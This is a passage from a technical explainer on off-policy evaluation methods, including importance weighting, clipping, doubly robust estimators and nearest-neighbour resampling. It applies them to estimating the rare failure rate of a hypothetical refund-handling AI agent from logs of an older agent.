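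Doroudi and colleagues call a selection method unfair if it chooses the worse policy more often than the better one, and they show that importance weighting can be unfair even though each estimate is unbiased. They also use the largest possible weights to calculate how many cases are enough to guarantee fairness. For the two refund candidates, that number is almost nine trillion. They acknowledge that such bounds are conservative in general, and this one is very conservative, since about 1.4 million cases would give the shop an even chance of choosing correctly. In one of their simulations, with interactions of up to 80 steps, the median weighted estimate of a policy's reward was 0.01, when the reward was typically about 39.5. Such extreme errors arise because weights multiply over the steps of a long interaction.

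The direction of the error depends on what the analyst is estimating. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, studied estimates of a classifier's average loss from small, unrepresentative samples. Most of their estimates were too high, and a few were far too low. For rare failures, usually most estimates are too low and a few are far too high, because the estimate cannot fall below zero but a single heavily weighted failure can push it far above the true rate. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2021) note that an estimator can have a well-controlled mean squared error and still be heavy-tailed, so a small mean squared error doesn't rule out these outliers.

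### Self-normalised weights

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

p̂_SN = (w₁F₁ + … + wₙFₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The expected weight is 1 under coverage, so the two denominators are close in large logs. Whiteley's *Monte Carlo Methods* shows that this estimator is consistent but has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the refund example, the bias is about 0.01 per cent of p.

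Self-normalisation barely improves the precision of a rare-failure estimate. For the refund logs, Owen's approximate variance formula gives a relative error of 31.59 per cent with self-normalisation, against 31.62 per cent with plain weighting. The sum of all the weights barely varies between logs, so dividing by it does little to reduce the uncertainty in the number of failures.

The more useful property of self-normalisation is that the result does not depend on whether 1 stands for a failure or a success. But if the shop uses plain weighting to estimate the new agent's success rate and subtracts it from 1, the relative error in p rises from 32 to 59 per cent, because the weights of all the successful cases add their own random variation. Anyone who uses plain weighting for a rare failure should therefore code the failure as 1.

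Self-normalisation also makes the two codings agree when there is no coverage. If the old agent never immediately refunded a disputed claim, plain weighting gives an estimate of 0 or 0.005, depending on the coding. Self-normalisation gives 0 with either coding, but this estimate is no better informed than those from plain weighting.

Owen notes that self-normalisation also requires the logging policy to cover everything the target policy does, including actions that cannot fail. If the new agent also offers harmless store credit to a tenth of ordinary customers, as in the earlier example, plain weighting remains correct on average because no failures are missing. But the average weight falls to 0.901, so the self-normalised estimate converges to 0.001/0.901 = 0.00111, which is 11 per cent too high.

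### Clipping

Analysts often clip large weights, replacing w with the smaller of w and a chosen limit c. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Instance Reweighting for Off-Policy Learning* that a small c reduces variance but introduces bias. Clipping lowers the weights of some failures and never raises any, so it can only bias the estimated failure rate downward, which makes the target policy look safer than it is.

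With c = 5, each failure in the refund logs counts as 5 instead of 10, and the expected estimate is 0.0005, half the true rate. The standard deviation also halves, to 16 per cent of p. But the root mean squared error, which includes the bias, rises from 32 to 52 per cent of p, and it would not fall below 50 per cent however many logs we collected.

Clipping looks much better in the example with photographs, where a limit of 5 cuts the root mean squared error from 224 to 52 per cent of p. But it does this by almost eliminating the contribution of failures without a photograph, so nearly every log gives an estimate of about half the true value. That trade-off may be sensible when estimating an average reward, but for a safety decision, clipping hides the failures that the old agent's caution had already made rare in the logs.

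The analyst can put an upper bound on how much clipping has removed. A failure whose weight w is above c loses the fraction 1 − c/w of its contribution. The total loss is largest if every clipped action fails, in which case it equals 1 minus the average weight after clipping. In the original refund example, that average is 0.9975, so p lies between 0.0005 and 0.0005 + 0.0025 = 0.003, apart from sampling error. This range is wide for the same reason that bounds without coverage are.

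Smoother alternatives to clipping can also underestimate the failure rate. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the plain average with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, and reports lower variance and greater robustness when the data are heavy-tailed. The parameter inside the exponentials must be negative to damp large values, and the estimate then can't exceed the plain average. With a parameter of −0.1, ten failures of weight 10 in 100,000 cases give an estimate of 0.00063 instead of 0.001.

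### Logs from several policies

Many teams have logs from more than one earlier policy. Agarwal and colleagues show that pooling such logs can be worse than discarding some of them. In their small example, which has one record from a policy similar to the target and one from a very different policy, dropping the second record reduces the variance of the estimate from 64.27 to 4.27.

Rare failures can produce the same effect. Suppose the shop once made its old agent stricter, so that it immediately refunded only 0.05 per cent of disputed claims, and then logged another 100,000 cases. These cases contain 0.1 failures on average, each with a weight of 1,000. If the shop pools both sets of logs and gives every failure its own weight, the relative error rises from 32 to 159 per cent.

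The remedy is to divide by the average propensity of the two policies, a method Owen calls the balance heuristic. The average of 0.05 and 0.0005 is 0.02525, so every failure has a weight of about 19.8, whichever policy produced it. The relative error is 31 per cent, slightly lower than with the first set of logs alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this estimator is unbiased and has lower variance than naive pooling, but it requires the propensity of each logged action under both policies.

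### Propensities that must be estimated

If the logs do not include propensities, the analyst has to estimate them, usually by fitting a model that predicts the logged action from the state. Zhang and colleagues derive the bias that results from using estimated propensities as though they were correct. For a failure rate, their formula becomes

relative bias = E_target[true propensity / estimated propensity | F] − 1

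Only errors in the propensities of failed actions affect the estimate. Suppose the old agent's true probability of immediately refunding a disputed claim is 0.05. If the model estimates it as 0.1, the estimated failure rate is half the true rate. If the model estimates it as 0.025, the estimated failure rate is twice the true rate.

The smallest propensities are also the hardest to estimate, because the logs contain few examples of the action. Zhang and colleagues found this in KuaiRec, a large recommendation dataset, where items that appeared less often had lower and more uncertain estimated propensities. Their method reduces the influence of records whose weights are large and whose propensities are uncertain. They designed it for learning better policies and report improved results there, but when estimating a failure rate, reducing the weights of failures has the same drawback as clipping.

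Nonetheless, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that estimating propensities from the same logs often gives a lower mean squared error than using the true ones. Suppose that by chance the old agent immediately refunded 60 of 1,000 disputed claims instead of the expected 50, and that 12 of these refunds failed. With the true propensity of 0.05, the weight is 10 and the estimate is 12 × 10/100,000 = 0.0012. Using the observed frequency of 0.06 corrects for the surplus of refunds by lowering the weight to 8.33 and the estimate to 0.001.

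In the refund example, this correction reduces the relative error only from 32 to about 29 per cent. It removes the variation in how many immediate refunds the old agent made, but not the variation in how many of them failed. The second source of variation is larger when a risky action usually turns out well, so the correction helps less as failures become rarer.

The correction also needs enough examples of each action. In the version with photographs, a log of 100,000 cases includes about 500 disputed claims without a photograph, and usually none of these gets an immediate refund. If one does, the observed frequency is 1 in 500, four times the true propensity, so the refund's weight is 250 instead of 1,000. The estimated failure rate averages about 0.0006 over all possible logs when it uses observed frequencies, compared with 0.001 when it uses the true propensities.

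An organisation that uses software to make decisions can record the exact probability of each action instead of estimating it. Agarwal and colleagues consider the availability of propensities a very mild assumption, since the operator designed the logging policy and can store its code. An analyst who has the exact propensities can still try estimated ones and compare the results. Decisions made by staff have no such code, so the propensities of their rarest actions will always be estimates based on a few examples.

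## Weights over long interactions and corrections with a model

So far the refund agent has made one decision per case. When it makes several, importance weighting compares the probability of the whole trajectory under the two policies. The environment behaves the same way under both, so its probabilities cancel and the weight is a product of one ratio per step:

w = ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratio_T, where ratio_t = π_target(a_t | s_t) / π_logging(a_t | s_t)

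and T is the horizon. The estimate of p is still the average of wF, and n logged trajectories are still worth about n/W from a direct trial, where W is the average weight of the target policy's failures. Over many steps, W can become enormous.

### How the weights grow

Suppose the agent sends 20 messages before it decides on the refund, and phrases each one either formally or casually. The old agent picks each style with probability 0.5, while the new agent is casual with probability 0.854. The phrasing doesn't affect what the customer does. The ratio for one message is 0.854/0.5 = 1.71 if it is casual and 0.146/0.5 = 0.29 if it is formal. Under the old agent, these ratios average 1 and their squares average 1.5.

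If the choices are independent, the averages of the squares multiply. After 20 messages the average squared weight, or second moment, is 1.5²⁰, which is about 3,300. The refund decision still contributes a factor of 10, so W rises from 10 to about 33,000. A log of 100,000 cases now gives as much information as about three cases of a direct trial, down from 10,000. The relative error rises from 32 per cent to about 1,800 per cent, solely because of a difference in phrasing that cannot affect the failure rate.

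Most logged trajectories have almost no weight. The most common mix under the old agent is ten casual and ten formal messages, for which the phrasing ratios multiply to about 0.001. Only one trajectory in 780 has 17 or more casual messages, but these trajectories carry two-thirds of the total weight. If a log has ten failures, probably none of them will have that many casual messages, and more than half of such logs give an estimate below a tenth of the true rate.

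Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that this happens in general. As the horizon grows, a trajectory's weight converges to zero with probability one, even though its average stays at 1. In the long run, the weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−c) per step, where c is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much they differ. In the phrasing example, this factor is 0.71.

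They also prove that the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the horizon once the horizon is long enough. The estimate equals the true value on average, but the chance that a single trajectory gives more than half that value shrinks exponentially. The few trajectories that do must therefore have exponentially large weights, which cause the high variance. The proof assumes that the single-step ratios stay within fixed limits and that the process settles into a stable long-run pattern under the logging policy.

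It also assumes that the policies keep differing throughout the interaction. A step where they act alike has a ratio of 1, so any number of such steps leaves the weight unchanged. If the shop only wants to know what the new refund rule would do, it should evaluate a version of the new agent that keeps the old phrasing, which brings W back to 10.

### Leaving out later decisions

A decision can't affect a failure that has already happened. *Per-decision weighting* uses this fact by multiplying each outcome only by the ratios up to the step where it occurs. Let F_t equal 1 if the trajectory's first failure happens at step t, and 0 otherwise. The estimate is then the average over trajectories of

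F₁ × ratio₁ + F₂ × ratio₁ × ratio₂ + … + F_T × ratio₁ × … × ratio_T

This estimate is unbiased because the omitted ratios average 1 whatever came before them.

The benefit of per-decision weighting depends on when failures happen. Suppose the failure is a disclosure of private data, which is equally likely at each of the 20 messages regardless of phrasing. The average weight of a failure is about 8 at the fifth message, 58 at the tenth and 3,300 at the twentieth. Averaged over all 20 messages it is about 500, so per-decision weighting makes the logs nearly seven times as informative as before. The last three messages account for 70 per cent of that average. If the failure can only happen at the final step, as with the refund, per-decision weighting makes no difference.

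The weight only has to include the ratios up to the step where the failure becomes unavoidable, which may be long before anyone notices it. If the agent refunds a fraudulent claim at the third message and the chat continues for another 17, the shop can leave out the later ratios, even if it discovers the fraud a month later. If the agent could still cancel the refund during the chat, the shop would have to include the ratios for those later decisions, because they would affect whether the case fails.

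Per-decision weighting can increase the variance of an average-reward estimate. Liu and colleagues construct two-step problems whose variances can be calculated exactly. In one of them, the variance is 0.12 with whole-trajectory weighting and 0.24 with per-decision weighting. The increase occurs because there are rewards at both steps, and shortening the weights can increase the covariance between the two weighted rewards. A trajectory has at most one first failure, so this covariance cannot cause the same increase when estimating a failure rate. Their variance formula therefore implies that per-decision weighting is never less precise than whole-trajectory weighting for a failure rate.

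The variance usually still grows exponentially, though. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of per-decision weighting is at most proportional to T² if later outcomes shrink fast enough to offset the growing weights. Discounting later rewards can shrink them, but a failure rate has no discount, so failures would have to become rarer as the interaction continues. In the phrasing example, the largest single-step ratio is 1.71, so the chance of a first failure would have to fall by more than 41 per cent from each message to the next, which happens in few systems.

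### Weights on states and actions

The 20 phrasing ratios are useless because the shop's failures depend only on whether the claim is disputed and whether the agent refunds it. We can replace the product with a single ratio for the step where the failure occurs:

(probability that the target policy reaches state s at step t and takes action a) / (the same probability for the logging policy)

Liu and colleagues show that this *state-action ratio* is the average of the per-decision products over all logged trajectories that reach s at step t and take a. Averaging removes the variation among trajectories that reach the same state and action by different routes. In the refund chat, if the state records only the stage of the conversation and whether the claim is disputed, an immediate refund on a disputed claim has a ratio of 10 again.

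With exact ratios, the precision formula from the single-decision case still applies, but W is now the average state-action ratio at the target policy's failures. The horizon affects precision only if it changes that average. Liu and colleagues prove that when the ratios are bounded, the variance of an estimate of average total reward is at most proportional to T². They also give an example where the variance is proportional to T², because the first action decides whether every later step earns a reward.

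Unlike whole-trajectory weighting, this method assumes that the state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next, including whether a failure has already occurred. For example, if a formal message early in the chat makes some customers more likely to submit false evidence, the estimate will be wrong if the state omits that message's phrasing. But if the state is the complete text so far, each state can be reached in only one way. The state-action ratio then equals the per-decision product, so the method has no advantage over per-decision weighting.

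Analysts can also replace the action with a summary, such as the category of a recommended item. In *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues discuss an existing estimator that does this. It is unbiased if the action affects the outcome only through that summary and the context.

Simplifications of this kind are risky for rare failures. In the earlier photograph example, the old agent very rarely made an immediate refund on a disputed claim that had no photograph. Dropping the photograph from the state gives every failure a weight of 9.95 and cuts the relative error from 224 to 32 per cent. This is legitimate in that example because immediate refunds fail equally often with and without a photograph. If they instead failed with probability 0.02 with a photograph and 0.38 without, the true failure rate would still be 0.001, but the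 simplified estimate would converge to 0.00011, about a ninth of the true rate. The estimate would be wrong because the analyst created hidden confounding by discarding a variable that the logs contained.

### Fitting the ratios

Even with a suitable state, the analyst rarely knows how often the target policy would reach it. The analyst can estimate from the logs where each action leads, then calculate how often the target policy would visit each state. This works well for the refund chat, where the logs contain thousands of examples of every ordinary step, but badly if failures happen only after an unusual sequence of events. If only five logged trajectories reached the state where failures begin, the estimated frequency of that state has a relative error of about 45 per cent, and estimating how often failures follow adds further error.

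Liu and colleagues show that when the ratios are approximate, the estimate's mean squared error is at most twice the variance it would have with exact ratios, plus 2T² times the mean squared error of the ratios. The second term does not shrink when failures are rare, so a ratio model with a small error can still give a useless estimate. In the refund example, a model that assigns a ratio of 1 to every final decision has a mean squared error of only 0.043, because 99 per cent of cases are ordinary and have a true ratio of 1. Yet it returns the old agent's failure rate, 0.0001, as the estimate for the new one.

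The ratios need to be accurate at the failures, but a general fitting procedure gives those cases very little weight. An analyst could weight them more heavily, though with ten failures there is little data to fit.

### Weights on outcomes

Taufiq and colleagues go further and drop both state and action from the weight. Their estimator multiplies each outcome y by

w(y) = (probability of y under the target policy) / (probability of y under the logging policy)

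This ratio equals the average of the ordinary weights among logged records with outcome y, so they estimate it with a regression that predicts the ordinary weight from the outcome. They developed the method for single decisions. Apart from coverage, it requires no new assumption about how actions cause outcomes, and they prove that with exact ratios its variance is never higher than plain importance weighting's. The variance falls most when records with the same outcome have very different weights, as they do when there are many possible actions.

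For a failure that either happens or doesn't, this approach is circular. The only ratio that matters is w(1), the target policy's failure rate divided by the logging policy's. In the first photograph example w(1) is 9.95, but anyone who knew that number could multiply it by the logging policy's failure rate to get the target policy's.

If the analyst estimates w(1) from the same logs, the estimate is the average weight of the logged failures. Multiplying this by the fraction of cases that failed gives the total weight of the failures divided by n, which is the plain importance-weighting estimate. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that fitting the weights as a linear function of the total reward returns exactly the plain estimate. With only two possible outcomes, every function of the outcome is linear, so a more flexible regression can't help.

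Taufiq and colleagues fit the ratios on one set of records and compute the estimate on another, so their results may differ from those of plain weighting. When failures are rare, this split leaves fewer of them for both fitting and estimation. If the shop divides its ten failures equally, the evaluation half contains five, and random variation in that count alone gives a relative error of 45 per cent.

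The method did well in their experiments, where the outcomes were less extreme. On seven classification datasets, with a reward of 1 for the correct label, it had the lowest mean squared error of the six methods they compared. On the Digits dataset, for example, its error was 0.0034, against 0.163 for plain weighting. Another test, closer to estimating a failure rate, used records of twin births in the United States to estimate how being the heavier twin affects mortality in the first year of life. The mean absolute error was 0.062 with 50 evaluation records and 0.061 with 3,200. Since 64 times as many records made almost no difference, most of the remaining error probably came from the fitted weights. An error of 0.061 may be tolerable when estimating a large effect, but it is 61 times the refund agent's failure rate.

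### The doubly robust estimator

Another way to reduce variance is to predict the outcomes and use importance weights only for the prediction errors. Let f̂(s, a) be a model's prediction of the probability that action a fails in state s. For each logged state, the model's prediction for the target policy is

v̂(s) = Σ π_target(a | s) × f̂(s, a)

summed over the available actions. The average of v̂(s) over the logs is the direct method's estimate. Its error is the average of F − f̂(s, a) that we would see under the target policy, and importance weighting can estimate this from the logs. Adding the correction gives the doubly robust estimator:

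p̂_DR = average of [ v̂(s) + w × (F − f̂(s, a)) ]

This estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the weights or the model is correct. If the weights are correct, the second term removes the model's error on average, for any model chosen independently of the logs. If the model is correct, F − f̂(s, a) averages zero for every state and action, so errors in the weights introduce no bias.

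Jiang and Li extended the estimator to long interactions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The correction now applies at every step, working backwards from the end:

D_t = v̂(s_t) + ratio_t × (F_t + D_{t+1} − f̂(s_t, a_t))

Here f̂ predicts the probability of a first failure at step t or later, and D_{t+1} is zero once the trajectory has failed or ended. The estimate of p is the average of D₁. Unrolling the formula shows that the prediction error at each step is still weighted by the product of all the ratios so far.

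The model's effect depends on its predictions for the rare cases that matter. If it predicts zero failure everywhere, v̂ and f̂ are zero and the formula becomes the average of wF, which is plain importance weighting. This can happen in practice, because a model trained on 100,000 records with ten failures can be right 99.99 per cent of the time by predicting that nothing fails.

A perfect model helps less than one might expect. For a single decision, the variance per logged case becomes

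variance of v(s) + average of w² × f × (1 − f)

where v and f are the true values. In the refund example, the first term is about 0.0001. The second comes from the immediate refunds on disputed claims, which make up 0.0005 of the log, and equals 0.0005 × 10² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0080. The total is 0.0081, compared with 0.0100 for plain weighting. With 100,000 cases, the relative error falls from 32 to 28 per cent.

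The model correctly predicts that an immediate refund on a disputed claim has a one-in-five chance of failing, but it can't predict which of these refunds will fail. That remaining uncertainty still has a weight of 10. The following table varies the probability that such a refund fails and keeps the rest of the example fixed, so p changes too.

| Probability that the refund fails | Relative error, plain weighting | Relative error, perfect model | Variance removed |
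|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 141% | 141% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 6% | 86% |
| 1 | 14% | 3% | 95% |

The gain is large only if the state and action nearly determine whether a failure occurs. That may be true of a robot arm that always hits an obstacle from a certain position, but it is seldom true of fraud, which usually depends on the customer's intention, something the logs don't record. Recording more about each case can make failures more predictable, but a model then has to learn a more detailed pattern from the same few examples.

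In practice the shop would also have to learn the failure probability from its logs. It has 50 immediate refunds on disputed claims, and the fraction that failed has a relative error of 28 per cent as an estimate of that probability. If the model uses this fraction as its prediction, the errors on those 50 refunds sum to zero and the correction disappears. The doubly robust estimate then equals the direct method's, and both have a relative error of about 28 per cent. If the shop knew the failure probability from another source, the direct method would be far more accurate, but the shop would then hardly need the logged failures.

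A bad model can increase the variance. If it predicts that half of the immediate refunds on disputed claims will fail, the relative error rises to 35 per cent, which is worse than using no model. The estimate can also be negative. Suppose the shop has only 5,000 cases, with 50 disputed claims, three immediate refunds among them and no failures. Even if the model uses the correct failure probability of 0.2 for these refunds, the predictions v̂(s) sum to 5 and the corrections to −6, so the estimate is −0.0002. The estimator is still unbiased, but this estimate is useless because a failure rate cannot be negative.

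The unpredictable part of the outcome adds more error in long interactions. In the chat with 20 phrasing choices, a perfect model lowers the relative error only from about 1,800 to 1,600 per cent, because the uncertainty about the refund's outcome comes last and is multiplied by the full product of ratios. Combining the model with exact state-action ratios would fix this, if the shop can obtain them.

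Thomas and Brunskill's weighted version of the doubly robust estimator uses self-normalised weights. Their second method, MAGIC, blends this version with a purely model-based estimate, using the mixture with the lowest estimated mean squared error. In their simulations, MAGIC's mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

For a rare failure, that objective can favour a model that always estimates zero, because its squared error is so small. With 100,000 logged chats, the blend of zero and plain weighting with the lowest mean squared error would put 99.7 per cent of its weight on zero. An analyst who wants to know p should therefore examine the separate estimates as well as the blend.

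### How the estimators compare in benchmarks

These calculations use examples with known answers. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, by Voloshin, Le and colleagues, compares estimators on a wider range of problems. They tested 33 methods: four forms of importance weighting, eight direct methods and 21 hybrids, which include the doubly robust estimators and MAGIC. The eight environments range from small graphs with a few steps to Enduro, an Atari driving game with a horizon of 1,000 steps. Their Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS) generates its own logs, so researchers can vary the horizon, the randomness of the environment, the difference between the policies and the way the methods represent states.

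For each experiment, Voloshin and colleagues ran the target policy 10,000 times to establish its true average reward. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds and divided the mean squared error by the square of the true value. They also counted how often each method came within 10 per cent of the best performer.

No method was consistently best. MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation was near the top most often, in 30.0 per cent of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone, a direct method that learns the expected future reward of each state and action, was near the top in 23.7 per cent, and a method based on ratios of state frequencies was near the top in 19.0 per cent. The ratio method was much better than ordinary importance weighting over long horizons, as theory predicts, but it worked less well when the state was an image.

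Some results contradict common advice. Hybrids were sometimes clearly worse than the direct methods they were built on, especially in random environments or when the logging policy was unknown. They did better than the direct methods when data was plentiful or the model was badly misspecified. The difference between the policies could also matter more than the horizon. When the horizon was short and the policies were similar, lengthening the interaction made the error ten times larger, while a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made it a hundred times larger. On Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat the average of the logged rewards, which for a failure rate is the old policy's failure rate.

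COBS measures average reward, so its rankings of methods may not hold for the probability of a rare failure. For example, self-normalised per-decision weights tended to do best among the importance-weighting methods in COBS, but they would barely help in the refund chat, just as self-normalisation barely helped with a single decision.

The benchmark would also need a more accurate reference value for the true failure rate. With p = 0.001, a reference value from 10,000 runs would have a relative error of 32 per cent. Averaging over ten independent sets of runs would reduce this to 10 per cent, which is still too coarse to judge a good estimator, and a rarer failure would need many more runs. A researcher could avoid this problem by adding a rare failure to one of the suite's small graph or grid environments and calculating its probability exactly.

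## How nearest-neighbour resampling works

Nearest-neighbour resampling cuts the logged trajectories into single steps and joins these into new trajectories that follow the target policy. Each step, or *transition*, consists of a state, an action, an outcome and the next state. The analyst uses the new trajectories in place of those from a direct trial and counts how many fail. Importance weighting, by contrast, keeps each logged trajectory whole, so over a long interaction most trajectories end up with almost no weight.

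### From river flows to policies

The idea comes partly from hydrology. In *A nearest neighbor bootstrap for resampling hydrologic time series*, Lall and Sharma (1996) wanted to resample a record and preserve the dependence between successive values. Their method finds past moments that resemble the present one, picks one at random and copies the value that followed it.

A simulation that only copies recorded values can never produce a value missing from the record. Prairie, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2006), in *Modified K-NN Model for Stochastic Streamflow Simulation*, avoided this limitation by predicting the next flow from a curve fitted to the record and adding a randomly chosen past prediction error. The policy-evaluation methods described next copy logged steps unchanged, so they still have the limitation.

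The hydrologists did not need to consider actions, because a river has no policy. Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2010) added actions in *Model-Free Monte Carlo-like Policy Evaluation*, building "broken trajectories" from logged transitions that match what the target policy would do. Their estimator, *model-free Monte Carlo*, always takes the closest unused transition. In *K-Nearest-Neighbor Resampling for Off-Policy Evaluation in Stochastic Control*, Giegrich, Oomen and Reisinger (2023) instead pick at random among the K closest transitions and allow reuse.

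### The algorithm

The analyst first chooses K, a measure of distance between state-action pairs, and the number of paths to build. Each path then takes these steps:

1. Draw a starting state, for example from the first states in the logs.
2. Work out which action the target policy takes in the current state.
3. Find the K logged transitions whose state and action are closest to that pair.
4. Pick one of the K at random, with equal probability.
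5. Take its outcome, and move to the state that followed it in the log.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the path reaches the horizon.

The estimate is the average result over all the paths. Giegrich and colleagues prove that it is consistent for average rewards under conditions that include continuity and coverage. Their version assumes that the target policy always takes the same action in a given state at a given time. For a policy that randomises, like the new refund agent, the natural change is to draw the action at random in step 2, as the refund calculations below do.

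A larger K bases each step on more records, but the added records are less similar to the required state and action. In two of their three experiments, Giegrich and colleagues set K to the fourth root of the number of logged trajectories, which gives 10 neighbours for 10,000 trajectories.

### A path worked by hand

Suppose the shop's agent can give a customer store credit in each of three messages. Before each message, software scores the customer's annoyance from 0 to 10. The new agent gives £1 per point, and a chat counts as a failure if the credit comes to more than £18. The log contains three chats, A, B and C, handled by the old agent:

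| Logged step | Score before | Credit given | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 9 | £8 | 7 |
| A2 | 7 | £1 | 8 |
| A3 | 8 | £0 | 8 |
| B1 | 8 | £1 | 7 |
| B2 | 7 | £8 | 5 |
| B3 | 5 | £1 | 5 |
| C1 | 6 | £2 | 6 |
| C2 | 6 | £3 | 5 |
| C3 | 5 | £4 | 3 |

We'll count a difference of one point the same as a difference of £1 and measure straight-line distance, so two steps that differ by 2 points and £1 are √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 apart. With K = 2, one path might go as follows.

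At the first message, the score is 9, so the new agent gives £9. The closest logged steps are A1, at distance 1, and B2, at distance 2.24. A coin toss picks A1. The path records £8 of credit and moves to a score of 7.

In the second message, the new agent gives £7. The closest steps are B2, at distance 1, and A1, at distance 2.24. The coin toss selects B2, which adds £8 and moves the path to a score of 5.

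At the third message, the new agent gives £5. The closest steps are C3, at distance 1, and C2, at distance 2.24. The coin toss selects C3, which adds £4.

This path costs £20 in total, so it fails, even though no logged chat cost more than £10. Two choices at each of three steps give eight equally likely paths from a starting score of 9. They cost £20, £19, £24, £24, £16, £13, £15 and £14. The first four fail, so the estimated failure rate from that start is four in eight.

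The new agent would have given £9, £7 and £5 at these scores, or £21 in total, so copying the logged amounts introduces a small error at each step. If the analyst knows an action's immediate effect, as here, it is better to calculate it and use the log only for what happens next.

### Keeping used transitions in the pool

Model-free Monte Carlo removes each transition from the pool after using it, so the nine logged steps above could supply at most three paths. Because no two steps reuse the same random outcome, Fonteneau and colleagues could derive limits on the estimator's bias and variance. However, good matches run out as more paths are built. In *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories* (2012), Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues built between 1 and 100 paths of 15 steps from 10,000 transitions. Beyond a certain number of paths the estimates got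 worse, whereas estimates from real simulations of the policy kept improving.

The problem appears in the refund logs, where 50 of the 100,000 cases are immediate refunds on disputed claims, and 10 of those failed. If the shop builds 10,000 artificial cases for the new agent, it needs about 50 such refunds. It therefore uses all the logged ones, including the 10 failures, and the estimate is 10/10,000 = 0.001, which is correct. If the shop builds 100,000 artificial cases, it uses every logged case exactly once, and the estimate is 10/100,000 = 0.0001, which is the old agent's failure rate.

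Giegrich and colleagues avoid this by leaving used transitions in the pool, which also makes their method much faster. Because the pool stays the same, a computer can build many paths at the same time. It can also organise the pool once into a search tree, which finds neighbours without checking every record. With model-free Monte Carlo, every search depends on what earlier paths have removed. Under the settings in the 2023 paper, the computing time of model-free Monte Carlo grows in proportion to n² for n logged trajectories, compared with n^1.25 × log n for the newer method. In the experiments, the newer method was about ten times faster on medium-sized logs.

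A drawback of reuse is that one unusual transition can appear several times in the same path. One of the eight paths above uses A1 for all three messages. Giegrich and colleagues barred such repeats in two of their experiments, which reduced the bias. In the credit example, the same rule would cut the share of failing paths from four in eight to two in eight. Such a large change from a small technical choice is a sign that the log is far too short.

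### Why the method needs no propensities

Importance weighting needs propensities to correct for how often the old policy chose each action. Resampling doesn't need this correction because it uses only the outcomes of similar actions in similar states. On average, a fifth of the old agent's immediate refunds on disputed claims fail, whether the log has 50 of them or 500.

The old policy's choices still affect accuracy, because an action it rarely took has fewer logged examples, and the nearest ones may be quite different from what the target policy would do. Resampling also does not correct for hidden confounding. In the earlier example where staff recognised regular customers, it would produce the same wrong estimate as importance weighting.

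Resampling is especially useful when actions are continuous and the target policy always picks one exact value. A logging policy that draws its actions from a continuous range almost never picks that value, so importance weighting has no usable records. To include importance weighting in two of their comparisons, Giegrich and colleagues had to add random noise to the target policy's actions when calculating the weights.

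### Three experiments

Giegrich and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems.

The first was a *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard control problem in which each new state is a linear function of the last state and action, plus noise, and the costs are quadratic. This version had a two-dimensional state, a one-dimensional action and a horizon of 10. The logging policy chose its action by multiplying the state by random amounts, while the target policy used the best fixed multipliers.

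In the second, a trader had 20 time steps to sell three units of an asset. Asking for a higher price brings in more money but makes a sale less likely. The logging policy chose prices at random around the market price, and the target policy chose the best price for the time and stock remaining.

The third was bin packing, where 30 items of random size arrive one at a time and must go into bins of capacity 10. The logging policy chose at random among the bins with enough room, and the target policy used a known packing rule. States and actions are both discrete here, so the researchers needed a suitable measure of distance. They compared the contents of the bins just after each item went in, because only these contents affect what happens next.

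They compared resampling with seven alternatives: two forms of self-normalised importance weighting, a weighted doubly robust estimator, model-free Monte Carlo, two versions of fitted Q evaluation, and the plain average of the logged rewards. For each log size, they repeated the comparison 100 times on the regulator and 30 times on each of the other two problems. They took the true values from a million runs of the target policy, or 50,000 for bin packing.

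Resampling always beat both forms of importance weighting and the plain average, and it mostly matched or beat the other methods. The exception was the regulator, where fitted Q evaluation with a linear-quadratic regression performed best. The true expected reward in that problem is exactly a linear-quadratic function of the state and action, so the regression had the right formula. An analyst who knows the form of the answer should use it, but that form is rarely known for something like fraud.

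The standard deviation of the resampling estimates fell roughly with the square root of the number of logged trajectories, as it would in a direct trial. But all three experiments measured average total reward, so their results, like the COBS rankings, may not hold for rare failures.

### What happened to extreme outcomes in a market simulation

A later paper, *Limit Order Book Simulation and Trade Evaluation with K-Nearest-Neighbor Resampling*, provides some evidence about unusual outcomes. In it, Giegrich, Oomen and Reisinger (2024) used the method to simulate a futures market. Each state was a snapshot of a *limit order book*, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. They had about 12 million transitions, each covering 250 changes to the book. They used four-fifths of these to build paths of 60 transitions with K = 20.

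They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare simulated outcomes with real ones. For price changes over 60 transitions, the gap was 0.053 with resampling, 0.065 with a neural network trained to generate transitions, and 0.184 with transitions replayed at random. Adding recent price movements and trading activity to the state reduced the gap further, for example from 0.040 to 0.023 for price changes over 10 transitions.

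This statistic barely reflects rare events. If a simulator reproduced everything else perfectly but never produced an event with probability 0.001, the gap would be at most 0.001. The findings about extremes are therefore more relevant. The real market tended to reach extreme price changes slightly sooner than the simulation did. When the researchers simulated a trader placing very large orders, which were very rare in the data, they found "poor tail behaviour" and restricted their analysis to the middle half of the outcomes. They suggest combining resampling with a parametric model where the data are too sparse.

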